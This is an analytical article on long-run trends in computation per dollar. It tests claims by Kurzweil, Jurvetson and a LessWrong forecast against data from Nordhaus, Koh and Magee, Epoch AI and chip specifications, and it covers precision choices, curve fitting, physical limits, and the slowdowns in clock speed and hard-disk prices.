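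The available prices cover different things. The older points are for whole machines, while many of the recent ones are for graphics cards or single chips that only work as part of a computer. Nordhaus's example from 2005, a $218 processor in an $809 computer, suggests that switching from whole machines to chips could raise the apparent computation per dollar by a factor of nearly four, though only once.

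The date and source of a price matter less. Nvidia doesn't publish a list price for the H100, and press reports have put it between $25,000 and $40,000, a range that moves the point on the graph by a factor of 1.6. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on these chips in early 2023 bought 80% as much computation as it would at the H100's 2025 price.

### Falling precision

Precision is the number of bits a computer uses for each number. A 32-bit number can take about four billion values and an 8-bit number only 256. Circuits for 8-bit arithmetic are much smaller, so a chip can hold more of them. Neural networks usually tolerate the larger rounding errors, but many scientific calculations don't.

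This choice shifts the recent points much more than the choice of price does. The Titan X figures below come from Jurvetson, and the others come from the manufacturers' published specifications.

| Chip | Operations per second at 32 bits | At low precision | Ratio | Equivalent years of yearly doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia Titan X (2016) | 11 trillion | 44 trillion (8-bit) | 4 | 2 |
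| Tesla D1 (2021) | 22.6 trillion | 362 trillion (16-bit or 8-bit) | 16 | 4 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 67 trillion | 1,979 trillion (8-bit) | 30 | 5 |

The ratio rises because newer chips have special low-precision circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in neural networks. Jurvetson evidently used the higher figure for the D1, since he wrote that a TPU with 180 trillion operations per second was half as fast.

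A graph that switches from high to low precision partway through will exaggerate growth. For example, the Titan X cost $1,200, and the RTX 4090, a high-end Nvidia card released in October 2022, cost $1,599. The RTX 4090 performs about 83 trillion operations per second at 32 bits and 660 trillion at 8 bits, so comparing its 8-bit speed with the Titan X's 32-bit speed would overstate growth by a factor of about eight.

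| Precision used | Gain per dollar, 2016–2022 | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 bits for both cards | 5.6-fold | 2.5 years |
| 8 bits for both cards | 11-fold | 1.8 years |
| 32 bits for the older card, 8 bits for the newer | 45-fold | 1.1 years |

Only the last row comes close to a doubling every year, and it compares 32-bit arithmetic with 8-bit arithmetic. Jurvetson's graph probably does the same, because he placed the Titan X at its 32-bit speed and has since highlighted the H100's 8-bit performance.

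The H100 is a more extreme case. Even at $25,000, it offers only about a third as much 32-bit arithmetic per dollar as the Titan X did in 2016, partly because Nvidia charges data centres far more than it charges gamers. But it offers about twice as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar as the Titan X, so whether it belongs on a graph of record machines depends on which precision the graph uses.

In the graph's defence, a developer buying AI chips for a neural network that works well at 8 bits does get more for each dollar. But Jurvetson claims that his measure applies more broadly. When a reader, Ross Pantone, argued for measuring the cost of completing a specific task instead of operations per dollar, Jurvetson replied that the beauty of his measure was "its universal application to computation". That universality is hard to defend for chips whose advantage comes from doing one kind of computation.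 A weather forecaster who needs 64-bit numbers can't use most of the progress on the right-hand side of the graph.

### Does a new technology always take over?

Kurzweil explains the curve as a series of S-curves, one for each computing technology. Each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then flattens as it nears its limits and a new one takes over. He counts five so far: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth, so on this view its end would not stop progress in computing.

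Kurzweil explains this trend as feedback, in which engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. In his simplest model, computing power per dollar (V) is proportional to accumulated knowledge about how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V. This gives dV/dt = kV, so V grows exponentially at rate k. If spending on computing also grows, the growth rate itself rises.

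The feedback is plausible, but the model doesn't explain how one technology takes over from another. Its equations have no S-curves and no gap between one technology's decline and the next one's arrival. A forecaster needs to know whether engineers will keep finding new ways to turn knowledge into cheaper computing on time, and by keeping k constant, Kurzweil assumes that they always will.

One test of the theory is whether its supporters named the next technology in advance. In 2001 Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and thought it "obvious" that three-dimensional circuits would follow. He mentioned carbon nanotubes, which were already working in laboratories, and listed optical, DNA and quantum computing among the other candidates. Instead, GPUs and then ASICs took over the top of Jurvetson's graph. Both are silicon integrated circuits, like the processors they replaced. Kurzweil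 was partly right, since manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers beside AI processors, but this is a small part of what he described.

Jurvetson's 2016 post offers a second test. He correctly expected GPUs to lose their lead. He had invested in two possible successors, molecular electronics and quantum computing, and was also betting on new kinds of memory, including one made from carbon nanotubes. Five years later he said ASICs had taken the lead. He had not named them in 2016, although Google had announced its first TPU, an ASIC, in May of that year, months before his post.

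Hennessy explains well why specialised chips won. They do more arithmetic for each trip to memory and do less work to control the order of operations. But this explanation came after the event, and designers can't keep repeating these savings, because once a chip has shed most of its control overhead, there is little left to remove.

So the theory predicted that some technology would take over, but not which one or when. The timing matters most for a forecast. If computing per dollar normally doubles every year, a five-year gap between technologies leaves it at 1/32 of the trend level. Kurzweil says a takeover has already happened at least four times. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of another success, gives five in six after four successes in four tries. This estimate is probably too high, since people study the pattern in computing precisely because the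 earlier takeovers happened.

The speed of progress doesn't follow the takeovers closely either. Nordhaus found a slowdown in 1975–85 and a sharp acceleration after 1985, both within the era of integrated circuits. More recently, GPUs took over from ordinary processors, as the theory would suggest, yet Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of GPU computation fell by only 18.8% a year after 2015, slower than in any period since 1945 in Nordhaus's series.

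### The dispute with Tuomi

Ilkka Tuomi argued in a 2002 paper on Moore's law, and again in 2003, that computing had never followed the regular exponential trends people claimed for it. In his view, supporters could always find evidence for Moore's law because they kept changing what it meant and which data they used.

Tuomi also disagreed about the cause. He thought semiconductors had improved so quickly because of unusual economic conditions. For decades, chipmakers could sell almost anything they learned to make, so supply determined the pace of improvement. The microprocessor also let them pass much of the cost of designing complex products on to software companies. As these conditions changed, he expected Moore's law to become an increasingly misleading guide to the future.

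Jurvetson holds nearly the opposite view, calling the trend "exogenous to the economy" and writing that the Great Depression and the world wars made no meaningful difference to it. Nordhaus's data contradict this, because the largest break in his series comes around 1944, when governments were paying for electronic computers for the war effort. The graph's logarithmic scale would also hide the effects of most recessions.

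Kurzweil answered Tuomi with an example from his own experience. In 1967 he used a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that ran at 0.25 MIPS and cost several million dollars. By 2003 he could buy 1,000 MIPS for $2,000. If Tuomi were right, Kurzweil wrote, these computers "never really existed". He also accused Tuomi of trying to prove that information technology was growing linearly. KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil debates 'law of accelerating returns' with Denton, Tuomi* (2003) announced that the two men would debate the matter in person at a conference that year.

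Tuomi hadn't said that growth was linear. MIRI concluded that Tuomi and Kurzweil were using different definitions of "exponential", and that Tuomi's reply to Kurzweil made this clearer. Tuomi used the word in its strict sense, while Kurzweil used it loosely to mean very fast growth.

If the first machine in Kurzweil's example cost $3 million, performance per dollar rose six-millionfold in 36 years, which averages to a doubling every 1.6 years. Tuomi could accept that average and still deny that the growth was regular, so the example can't settle the question. Nordhaus's decade-by-decade rates, which range from 22% to 74% a year after 1945, support Tuomi on this point.

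Kurzweil can't easily fall back on the loose definition either, because he wrote in *How to Create a Mind* that the price-performance of information technologies follows "amazingly precise exponential trajectories". If he means only that computers have improved enormously, he is right, but no one can use that to predict how much computing $1,000 will buy in ten years. Tuomi's warning about forecasts has held up better, because the slowdown that Coyle and Hampton measured began within a few years of it.

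### The $1,000 brain

Kurzweil's best-known forecast from the graph is that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain by about 2020. In the 2001 essay he estimated that power as follows:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

The essay gives two dates for when computers will match the brain. In one place personal computers do so "by around 2020", and in another $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computation around 2023. The curve he fitted to his data agrees with the later date. For 2020 it gives only 1.1 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second, about 6% of a brain.

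A fair test of the hardware forecast should use low-precision arithmetic, because Kurzweil said in advance that his figures from 2000 onwards referred to neural-network calculations. He thought these were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary calculations. The table compares his curve with three Nvidia cards at their launch prices. The RTX 3080 went on sale in September 2020 for $699.

| Calculations per second for $1,000 | Kurzweil's curve | 32-bit | 8-bit | Curve divided by 8-bit figure |
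| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 (Titan X) | 6.5 × 10¹³ | 9.2 × 10¹² | 3.7 × 10¹³ | 1.8 |
| 2020 (RTX 3080) | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 4.3 × 10¹³ | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 3.3 |
| 2023 (RTX 4090) | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 26 |

Two adjustments to the 2020 figures would roughly cancel out. Converting to 2001 dollars would raise the figures by about half. But chipmakers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, and a neural connection arguably needs both for one calculation, so counting calculations instead of operations would halve the figures.

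The curve's forecasts held up well for a long time. At 8 bits, it had predicted growth of around 250,000-fold over 19 years, and in 2020 it was only about three times too high. By 2023 it was 26 times too high, because the curve keeps steepening and the hardware did not keep up. At 32 bits, the forecast was already 27 times too high in 2020.

In 2020, $1,000 bought about a sixtieth of the computing power Kurzweil estimated for a human brain, and in 2023 it bought about a forty-eighth. If computing power per dollar grew from the RTX 4090's level at 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for AI chips, $1,000 would buy the equivalent of a whole brain in about 2032. So the hardware forecast failed, by roughly a decade if growth continues at that rate.

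Using a smaller estimate of the brain's computing power can change whether the 2020 forecast counts as correct. Moravec estimated 10¹⁴ instructions per second by comparing the retina with computer vision programs, and Nordhaus used 10¹⁵. The RTX 3080's 8-bit performance per $1,000 therefore equals 3.4 brains by Moravec's estimate, a third of a brain by Nordhaus's, and a sixtieth by Kurzweil's. If Moravec's figure is used, the hardware more than met the forecast.

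Nobody knows which figure is right, and each factor in Kurzweil's estimate is disputable. Common estimates put the number of connections per neuron several times higher than his and the average firing rate far below his 200 a second, so the errors partly offset each other. It is also unclear whether one calculation per signal captures what a connection does. Kurzweil added that human-level intelligence would require the right software as well as enough hardware.

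He argued that the uncertainty about the brain was unimportant, since an error of several orders of magnitude would move the date by only a few years. That argument depends on the growth rate. If price-performance doubles every year, a hundredfold error shifts the date by 6.6 years. At 49% a year, it shifts the date by 11.5 years, and at the rate Coyle and Hampton found for GPUs after 2015, by more than 24 years.

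Forecasts that didn't specify a price did better. The introduction to Kurzweil (2003), in *Understanding the Accelerating Rate of Change*, summarises his 1999 book as predicting that computers would exceed the brain's computational power by 2020. On his estimate of the brain's power, supercomputers had done so by then. In 2001 he expected them to do so by 2010. According to the Top500 ranking, the fastest machine in 2010 performed about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The first to pass his estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ on the ranking's test, which uses 64-bit arithmetic, did so in 2013, three years later than he forecast. But supercomputers can also get faster because governments spend more on them, so this is weak evidence about computation per dollar.

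Kurzweil next predicts that in 2030, $1,000 will buy the computing power of about a thousand human brains, or 2 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second. That would require a 48,000-fold gain over the RTX 4090 in a little over seven years, or a doubling roughly every six months.

### Twenty more years

Jurvetson advises businesses to plan on another 20 years of the trend, which could mean either of two very different growth rates. After 20 years, a dollar would buy about 1,900 times as much computation at the average rate for the whole graph, but about a million times as much at the yearly doubling he reports for recent decades.

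The assumption is also hard to disprove as long as new points on the graph can come from a new kind of chip, a lower precision or a product that isn't for sale. A proper test would fix the precision in advance, adjust for inflation and count only chips that people can buy. Our World in Data's chart of GPU prices does most of this at 32-bit precision. A similar series at 8-bit precision would be a fairer test of what AI developers get for their money.

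The slowest growth Kurzweil reported for any period since 1910 was a doubling every three years, or tenfold per decade. If the best chip on sale in 2034 offers less than ten times as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar as the best in 2024, growth will have been slower than any he reported. For 32-bit arithmetic, Coyle and Hampton's rate for GPUs after 2015 was already slower, at one doubling every 3.7 years.

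A single year of data would not be enough to judge the trend. Epoch AI found that average performance per dollar spent on AI chips was nearly flat from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Over the whole period, it still grew much more slowly than doubling every year.

Lower precision can't contribute much more, because 8 bits can be halved only three more times, to 4, 2 and then 1. If each halving doubled a chip's speed, all three would make it eight times faster. To reach even the lower figure of 1,900, chipmakers would still need a factor of about 240 from other improvements.

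## Whether a century of computing data is exponential or faster

Growth in computing seems to have sped up during the twentieth century, so the recent rate on Jurvetson's graph is faster than the long-run average. From the same data, some researchers have concluded that shrinking doubling times are part of the trend, and others that the speed-up came from one or two breaks. If the first group is right, a forecaster should expect doubling times to keep shrinking, but if the second is right, the latest rate is a better guide.

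### Koh and Magee's record series

Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published those data in 2006. They tracked what a technology does for its users, whatever the device. Their storage series therefore runs from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks, and their transmission series from single cables to optical ones. Their processing series starts with mechanical calculators and ends with personal computers and supercomputers. They measured each function both as raw performance and per dollar, in 2004 prices:

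| Function | Performance measure | Cost measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storage | Information per unit of volume | Information per dollar |
| Transmission | Kilobits per second | Kilobits per second, per kilometre and dollar |
| Processing | Calculations per second | Calculations per second per dollar |

Five of the six series reach back to the nineteenth century. All six are record series, so a researcher has to find only the best device of each period, which helps when the data are patchy.

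Koh and Magee fitted a straight line to each series on a logarithmic scale and concluded that all six had grown at a roughly constant rate. They found no lasting sign of progress levelling off. *The Progress in Wireless Data Transport* (Amaya and Magee, 2008) gives the rates for information technology as 19% to 37% a year, or a doubling every two to four years.

Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, explained that growth should be exponential because engineers build on the capability they already have, so each year's improvement is proportional to the current level. He counted more than 40 long-term cases of exponential progress, at rates from about 1% to 45% a year. He also gave an example of the large forecasting errors that can come from choosing the wrong curve. An S-shaped curve fitted to Moore's original data levels off at fewer than 10,000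 components per chip, but by 2008 chips had about a billion.

Magee's own work with Mario Amaya also found an exception in wireless transmission, whose speed grew by 5% a year from 1895 to 1979 and by 51% a year after that, once engineers had introduced cellular networks. A single exponential fitted to the whole period grows by 17.6% a year. It puts the best wireless speed in 2007 at about 4 megabits per second, when ordinary Wi-Fi equipment already reached 54. When growth speeds up like this, a single exponential falls below the newest data, so its forecasts start out too low.

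### Letting the data choose the shape

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether Koh and Magee's six series bend in this way. They used a formula that can grow at, above or below an exponential pace:

performance = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

Here t is the year, α and β set the level and pace, and λ (lambda) sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary exponential e^(α + βt). Growth is slower than exponential when λ is positive and faster when it is negative.

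Under this formula, the improvement per year is β × performance^(1 − λ). That is proportional to performance if λ is zero, as Magee assumed, and to performance raised to the power 1.05 if λ is −0.05.

That small change has a large effect on doubling times. Differentiating the logarithm of performance gives the logarithmic growth rate, and from that the doubling time:

growth rate = β ÷ [1 + λ(α + βt)]

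doubling time = ln 2 × (1 + λα)/β + (λ ln 2) × t

The first term is a constant, so the doubling time changes by λ ln 2 every year. Suppose a technology's doubling time was four years in 1950 and λ is −0.05. The doubling time then shrinks by 0.0347 years annually, to 2.3 years in 2000 and 1.4 years in 2026. It reaches zero after 115 years, around 2065.

At that point performance becomes infinite, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. The first doubling takes 3.9 years, and each later one takes about 3.4% less time than the one before it, so an endless series of doublings takes only 115 years in total.

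The singularity date is very sensitive to λ. With the same doubling time in 1950, a λ of −0.04 moves it to 2094 and a λ of −0.06 moves it to 2046. Nagy and colleagues calculated a singularity year for each series but considered the uncertainties far too large for the dates to be meaningful.

They also changed how the fit treats errors. An ordinary regression assumes that each point's distance from the curve is independent of its neighbours'. In technology data, if the best machine of 1955 was unusually good for its date, the best machine of 1957 probably was too. Ten records from one decade then contain less information than ten independent measurements, and a method that ignores this will find bends that are only runs of luck. Nagy and colleagues let the correlation between two errors fade as the years between them increase:

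correlation = e^(−years apart/ρ)

If ρ were ten years, for example, errors five years apart would have a correlation of 0.61, and errors 30 years apart a correlation of 0.05.

Even with this allowance, λ was significantly negative in all six series. This is weaker evidence than six independent tests would give, because each function appears twice and the per-dollar series share much of their history with the others. The error model also assumes that a lucky run eventually fades and the series returns to its curve. In a random walk with drift, shocks accumulate instead of fading, so a series can bend for decades by chance. Nagy and colleagues compared several patterns of correlation, but in all of them the correlation between two points depended only on the time between them, which excludes a random walk.

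They did suggest a mechanism. An invention may need many separate advances, and it arrives when the last of them is ready. Under further assumptions about costs, the formula above follows from the statistics of when that last advance arrives. But the derivation allows λ to be negative, zero or positive, so it can't explain why these technologies accelerated.

### Three curves that fit about equally well

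Nagy and colleagues also tried two alternatives to a constant exponential. The first joined two exponentials at a single break, with the date determined by the fitting procedure. Jurvetson had warned them that people who pick the segments by eye can support almost any account of the trend. The second was the double exponential that Kurzweil favours, in which the growth rate grows exponentially, so the doubling time shrinks by a constant percentage each year and never reaches zero.

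A curve with more parameters nearly always fits better, so they compared the curves with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises each extra one:

BIC = number of parameters × ln(number of data points) − 2 × log-likelihood

The log-likelihood measures how probable the data are under the curve. A lower BIC is better, and in a series of 50 records, an extra parameter lowers it only if it makes the data more than about seven times as probable. The exponential has four parameters, the power function (the formula with λ) and the double exponential each have five, and the joined exponentials have six.

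The joined exponentials scored better than the power function for every series except transmission speed, and the double exponential scored worse than the power function for four of the six. These differences were too small to show which of the three fit best. Only the constant exponential was clearly worse, since both the power function and the joined exponentials fit significantly better in all six series.

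The choice of curve still matters, as an invented example shows. All three curves below have a doubling time of 4 years in 1950 and 2.3 years in 2000. The curve made of joined exponentials switches from the first doubling time to the second in 1980.

| Curve | Gain, 1950–2000 | Next 10 years | Next 25 years | Next 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joined exponentials | 82,000-fold | 21-fold | 2,100-fold | 4.4 million-fold |
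| Double exponential | 116,000-fold | 25-fold | 6,900-fold | 870 million-fold |
| Power function, λ = −0.05 | 85,000-fold | 28-fold | 15,000-fold | 3.6 trillion-fold |

On a logarithmic graph, scatter in the data would easily hide the differences between the three curves up to 2000. Yet by 2050 the highest forecast is more than 800,000 times the lowest. A good fit is not enough to choose between the forecasts, because the curves differ most in years with no data.

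The example also suggests that the curve's shape matters much less over ten years, where the forecasts differ by only about a third. Getting the current growth rate right is more important over that period.

Nagy and colleagues were wary of using any of the curves to forecast. They expected the joined exponentials to predict poorly despite their good scores, because a trend that has broken once may break again. They also said that fits to past data are unreliable unless tested on data held back from the fit. Farmer and others later ran such tests.

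Other researchers have continued to describe the same data as exponential. To check Kurzweil's graph, MIRI built an exponential series by extending Koh and Magee's data on processing per dollar to 2014. Figures that AI Impacts read from the extended series imply a doubling every 6 years from 1892 to 1940, every 1.7 years from 1940 to 2000, and every 1.2 years from 2000 to 2014. Nearly all of the change comes between the first two periods, so the data look more like one large break than a constant rate or a steady decline in doubling time. Nordhaus dates such a break to 1944. AI Impacts adds that the extended data seem to cover only ordinary processors and to fall sharply in the last few years, a fall that a series of record values would leave out.

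*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* cites Nordhaus's 2007 article among its evidence for constant yearly rates of improvement, although Nordhaus reported that break. A line with one bend can look nearly straight on a graph that covers a century.

### Why a curve with a singularity must fail

No machine can have infinite performance, so a power function with a negative λ must stop describing the data before its singularity. One reason is the Margolus–Levitin theorem, under which a physical system with average energy E needs a time of at least h/4E to change into a fully distinct state, where h is Planck's constant. A one-kilogram computer that used all the energy in its mass could make at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ such changes a second.

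This limit is much too high to help forecast the next decade. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If chip speed grew from that level along the worked example's curve, starting in 2026, it would pass the limit only eight months before the singularity. The theorem proves that the curve fails by 2065, but the failure could come in 2027 or in 2064.

Costs may interfere much earlier. Nagy and colleagues cite Jurvetson's 2004 observation that the price of a chip factory was doubling every three years, or rising tenfold per decade.

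### Ten times or a thousand times by 2030

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, based a concrete forecast on the choice of curve. Its author added one new point to Kurzweil's graph, AMD's RX 7600 graphics card, which performs 21.4 trillion 32-bit operations a second and cost $269.99. The author thought recent studies, which had found doubling times of two to three years, were poor guides because they cover only the GPU era, just one of the S-curves in Kurzweil's account.

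On the author's own curve, the doubling time was 0.93 years in 2023 and still shrinking. An ordinary exponential implied that computation would be about 10 times cheaper by 2030, while the super-exponential curve implied closer to 1,000 times. The author didn't know how a 1,000-fold gain could happen but "wouldn't want to bet against a curve that has held up for 123 years".

Most of the gap between 10 and 1,000 comes from the assumed current rate. A tenfold gain in seven years means doubling every 2.1 years. If the doubling time stayed at 0.93 years, the gain would be about 180-fold. Reaching 1,000 would take another factor of five or six, which would require the doubling time to fall to around half a year by 2030. Kurzweil's doubling times took most of a century to shrink from three years to one, so a curve like his, continued at its past pace, would give a gain closer to 250-fold than 1,000-fold.

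One commenter couldn't see how the curve produced a 1,000-fold gain in seven years. The author replied that the fit was "eyeballed" and the number was rough, but that a gain of less than 100-fold seemed unlikely.

#### How the curve would have done before

The same commenter asked how the model would have performed on past data. The author offered no such test, but claimed in the post that ten-year exponential forecasts would have been consistently wrong at any time in the past century, with errors that grew each decade. Nordhaus's data don't support this, since extending the previous period's rate gave a forecast that was too high in four of the six periods after 1945.

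Super-exponential forecasts from around 2000 did worse in the end. If the doubling time had kept falling in a straight line through the midpoints of the last two periods in Gray's *What Next?*, it would have reached zero in about 2009. Kurzweil's gentler curve held up until about 2020, but then it also greatly overestimated hardware progress.

A commenter who had designed chips pointed to a Wikipedia list of the cheapest hardware over time. On that list, a hundredfold gain took six years from 1997, then nine years from 2003, then eleven years to the RX 7600, so the doubling time lengthened from 0.9 years to about 1.7. The list is weak evidence because AI Impacts had earlier called it dubious and found that its 2015 entry was more than ten times cheaper than any price the group could find. But Coyle and Hampton also measured a slowdown, using separate data.

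#### Mixed precision

People in the comments also argued about which chip was the best value. The author's table listed the RTX 4090 at 82.6 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which is actually its 32-bit speed. The H100's 8-bit figure, 3,958 trillion, was a peak that applies only when the chip can skip zeros in the data, so the H100 looked 2.5 times better per dollar. A commenter supplied the RTX 4090's figure on the same basis, 1,321 trillion, which makes the RTX 4090 about six times better per dollar.

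#### Energy and price

A commenter also raised a physical objection based on Landauer's principle, which matters sooner than the Margolus–Levitin theorem. Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. The commenter thought a practical circuit would need more than 100 kT per bit (about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules at room temperature) to avoid errors from heat.

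The RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts, so each 8-bit operation takes roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, enough to erase 1.6 million bits at a practical energy level per bit. If an operation erases about 1,000 bits, which is only a guess, conventional chips could become around 1,600 times more efficient. Landauer's principle then leaves room for a 1,000-fold gain by 2030, but almost none for the growth that the same curve predicts afterwards. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could get around the limit but would require more operations and more space.

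The author replied that the forecast was mainly about economics. Price-performance can rise because chips get cheaper, even if they don't get faster, and heavy demand for AI might bring prices down quickly. Another commenter noted that Nvidia's prices were many times its manufacturing costs.

Company accounts quoted in the discussion suggest that lower profit margins could improve price-performance only a little. In the fiscal year to January 2024, Nvidia had revenue of $61 billion and spent $17 billion making its products. Selling them at cost would give a one-time 3.6-fold improvement and leave no money for research on the next chip. AMD, which makes the card in the author's forecast, had revenue of $23 billion and production costs of $12 billion, so selling at cost would give less than a twofold improvement.

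Electricity sets a tighter limit for anyone who runs chips constantly. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an RTX 4090 at full power uses about $390 of electricity a year, which over four years roughly equals its purchase price. Even if the card were free, the total cost of computation over those four years would fall only by half. Graphs that count only the purchase price could still show an enormous gain, but users would need far more efficient chips for their total costs to fall as much.

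#### The first three years

The tenfold forecast implied a gain of 2.7 times between 2023 and 2026, while the super-exponential forecast implied a gain of at least nine times, even if the doubling time had stayed at 0.93 years. The author's RX 7600 can be compared directly with AMD's RX 9060 XT, which launched in 2025 and was still on sale in 2026. The table uses launch prices and the manufacturers' published speeds, excluding the zero-skipping figures.

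| Older card | Newer card | Precision | Gain per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMD RX 7600 ($270) | AMD RX 9060 XT ($299) | 32-bit | 1.1-fold |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 ($1,599) | AMD RX 9060 XT ($299) | 8-bit | 1.7-fold |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 ($1,599) | Nvidia RTX 5090 ($1,999) | 32-bit or 8-bit | 1.02-fold |

All of these gains fall short of even the tenfold path, but chips for AI data centres have done better. Epoch AI estimates their gain at 49% a year, or 2.2-fold between 2023 and 2025. That is slightly more than the 1.9-fold gain on the tenfold path and about half the minimum gain on the super-exponential curve.

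A new kind of chip could still appear before 2030, as the author hoped. If AI chips kept improving at Epoch AI's rate through 2026, they would be 3.3 times better value than in 2023. To reach a 1,000-fold gain over 2023, they would then have to improve another 300-fold in four years, doubling about every six months. The fastest rate Nordhaus measured in any period was a doubling every 11 months.

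## Clock speed, memory and disk trends that slowed

A curve of computation per dollar combines progress in many components, and some of them fell below their own exponential trends while the overall curve kept rising. When MIRI tried to check Kurzweil's graph in a 2014 post, it collected several examples, including clock speed, hard disks and DRAM (a computer's main working memory). Each slowed for a different reason.

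### Clock speed and the end of Dennard scaling

A processor's clock sets how many steps it takes per second. Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 16 megahertz in 1985 and at 3.8 gigahertz (GHz) in late 2004, a doubling every 2.4 years. By 2024 its fastest chip reached 6.2 GHz, but only in short bursts. At the pace from 2004 to 2024, a doubling takes about 28 years.

The earlier growth depended on Dennard scaling, a rule that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described in 1974. A switching transistor uses power in proportion to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), the square of the voltage, and the clock speed. If engineers shrink every dimension by 30% and also cut the voltage by 30%, twice as many transistors fit in the same area and each can switch 1.4 times faster, but the heat per square millimetre doesn't rise. The table shows what one such generation does to a chip,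 and what happens if the voltage can't fall.

| Change per generation | Dennard scaling | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance of each | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

Leakage stopped the voltage from falling. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, and engineers have to lower this threshold along with the supply voltage or the transistor switches too slowly. But a transistor that is off still lets a little current through, and this leakage grows roughly tenfold for every 0.1 volts the threshold drops. Cutting the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 volts raises leakage about 10,000-fold. Leakage was once a negligible part of a chip's power, but by the early 2000s it was a large part.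 Current also leaked through the insulating layer inside each transistor because the layer was only about five atoms thick.

Supply voltages fell from 5 volts in the 1980s to a little over 1 volt and have stayed near 1 volt since. Intel's 3.8 GHz chip already gave off up to 115 watts of heat, and in October 2004 the company cancelled a 4 GHz version.

The problem didn't go away when designers stopped raising clock speeds, because power per area still grows 1.4-fold per generation (last column of the table). After four generations, a chip that runs all its transistors at once needs four times the power, so designers have to leave part of it idle or run it slowly. MIRI said this "dark silicon" problem might eventually slow growth in computation per dollar too.

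#### What the roadmap projected

The chip industry began publishing shared roadmaps in the early 1990s so that makers of chips, tools and materials could prepare for the same generation of chips at the same time. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* used the 2002 edition of the international roadmap to plot the trend in clock speed from 2001 to 2016. MIRI notes that actual clock speeds fell far short of that trend. The table compares the roadmap's figures with the clock speed of the fastest desktop chip Intel had sold by each year, including speeds the chip could reach only in short bursts.

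| Year | Roadmap | Intel | Roadmap divided by Intel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 1.7 GHz | 2.0 GHz | 0.8 |
| 2004 | 4.0 GHz | 3.8 GHz | 1.05 |
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 3.8 GHz | 1.8 |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 3.9 GHz | 3 |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 4.4 GHz | 6.5 |

IBM sold mainframe processors that ran at 5.5 GHz, but even against those the 2016 figure was five times too high.

The roadmap's engineers projected a doubling every 3.7 years, well below the historical pace. The projection was nearly exact two years out, but it failed because the trend broke just after that. The engineers had the best information about the next generation of chips, and companies were using the roadmap as a target, which should have helped the projection come true. Moore's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy evidently has limits, since an agreement among firms to spend what it takes to make transistors smaller doesn't make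 them leak less current.

The last edition of the international roadmap came out in 2016. By then only four companies made the most advanced chips, down from 19 in 2001, so there was much less to coordinate. That edition expected transistors in processors to stop shrinking after 2021, mainly because further shrinking would no longer be economical. The roadmap was much too optimistic about clock speed, but its last edition was probably somewhat too pessimistic about transistor density, which chipmakers have continued to increase since.

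#### More cores instead of faster ones

Transistor counts kept growing after 2004, and designers spent the extra transistors on doing more things at once. A processor's peak speed is the product of three numbers:

operations per second = cores × operations per core per clock tick × clock speed

Intel's 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 had one core that could do four 32-bit floating-point operations per tick, for a peak of 15 billion a second. AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X, from 2024, has 16 cores that can each do 64 per tick at 4.3 GHz, for a peak of 4.4 trillion. That 290-fold gain came from 16 times the cores, 16 times the work per tick and a clock only 1.13 times faster. Both chips cost about $640 at launch, so peak performance per dollar doubled every 2.4 years even before adjusting for inflation.

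This explains how computation per dollar could keep growing after Dennard scaling ended, midway through the quarter century to 2015. AI Impacts estimates that it grew tenfold about every four years over that period, although growth was slower in the last six to eight years.

However, Coyle and Hampton's benchmarks showed that extra cores often do little to speed up a single task. If 95% of a program can run in parallel, 16 cores make it about nine times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than 20 times faster, because the remaining 5% still runs on one core.

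### Hard disks and the Thai floods

The price of disk storage per megabyte fell by a factor of 1.6 million between 1980 and 2010, according to a textbook series by Bryant and O'Hallaron, one of the sources MIRI used. At that rate, the amount of storage a dollar bought doubled every 17 months.

In October 2011 floods swamped factories in Thailand, which made around 40% of the world's hard drives. The online backup company Backblaze saw the price of a 3-terabyte drive rise from about $130 to about $350 within weeks. Intel cut its revenue forecast for the quarter by $1 billion because computer makers couldn't get drives to go with its processors. MIRI reports that some computing providers had set their prices expecting storage to keep getting cheaper, and had trouble honouring them.

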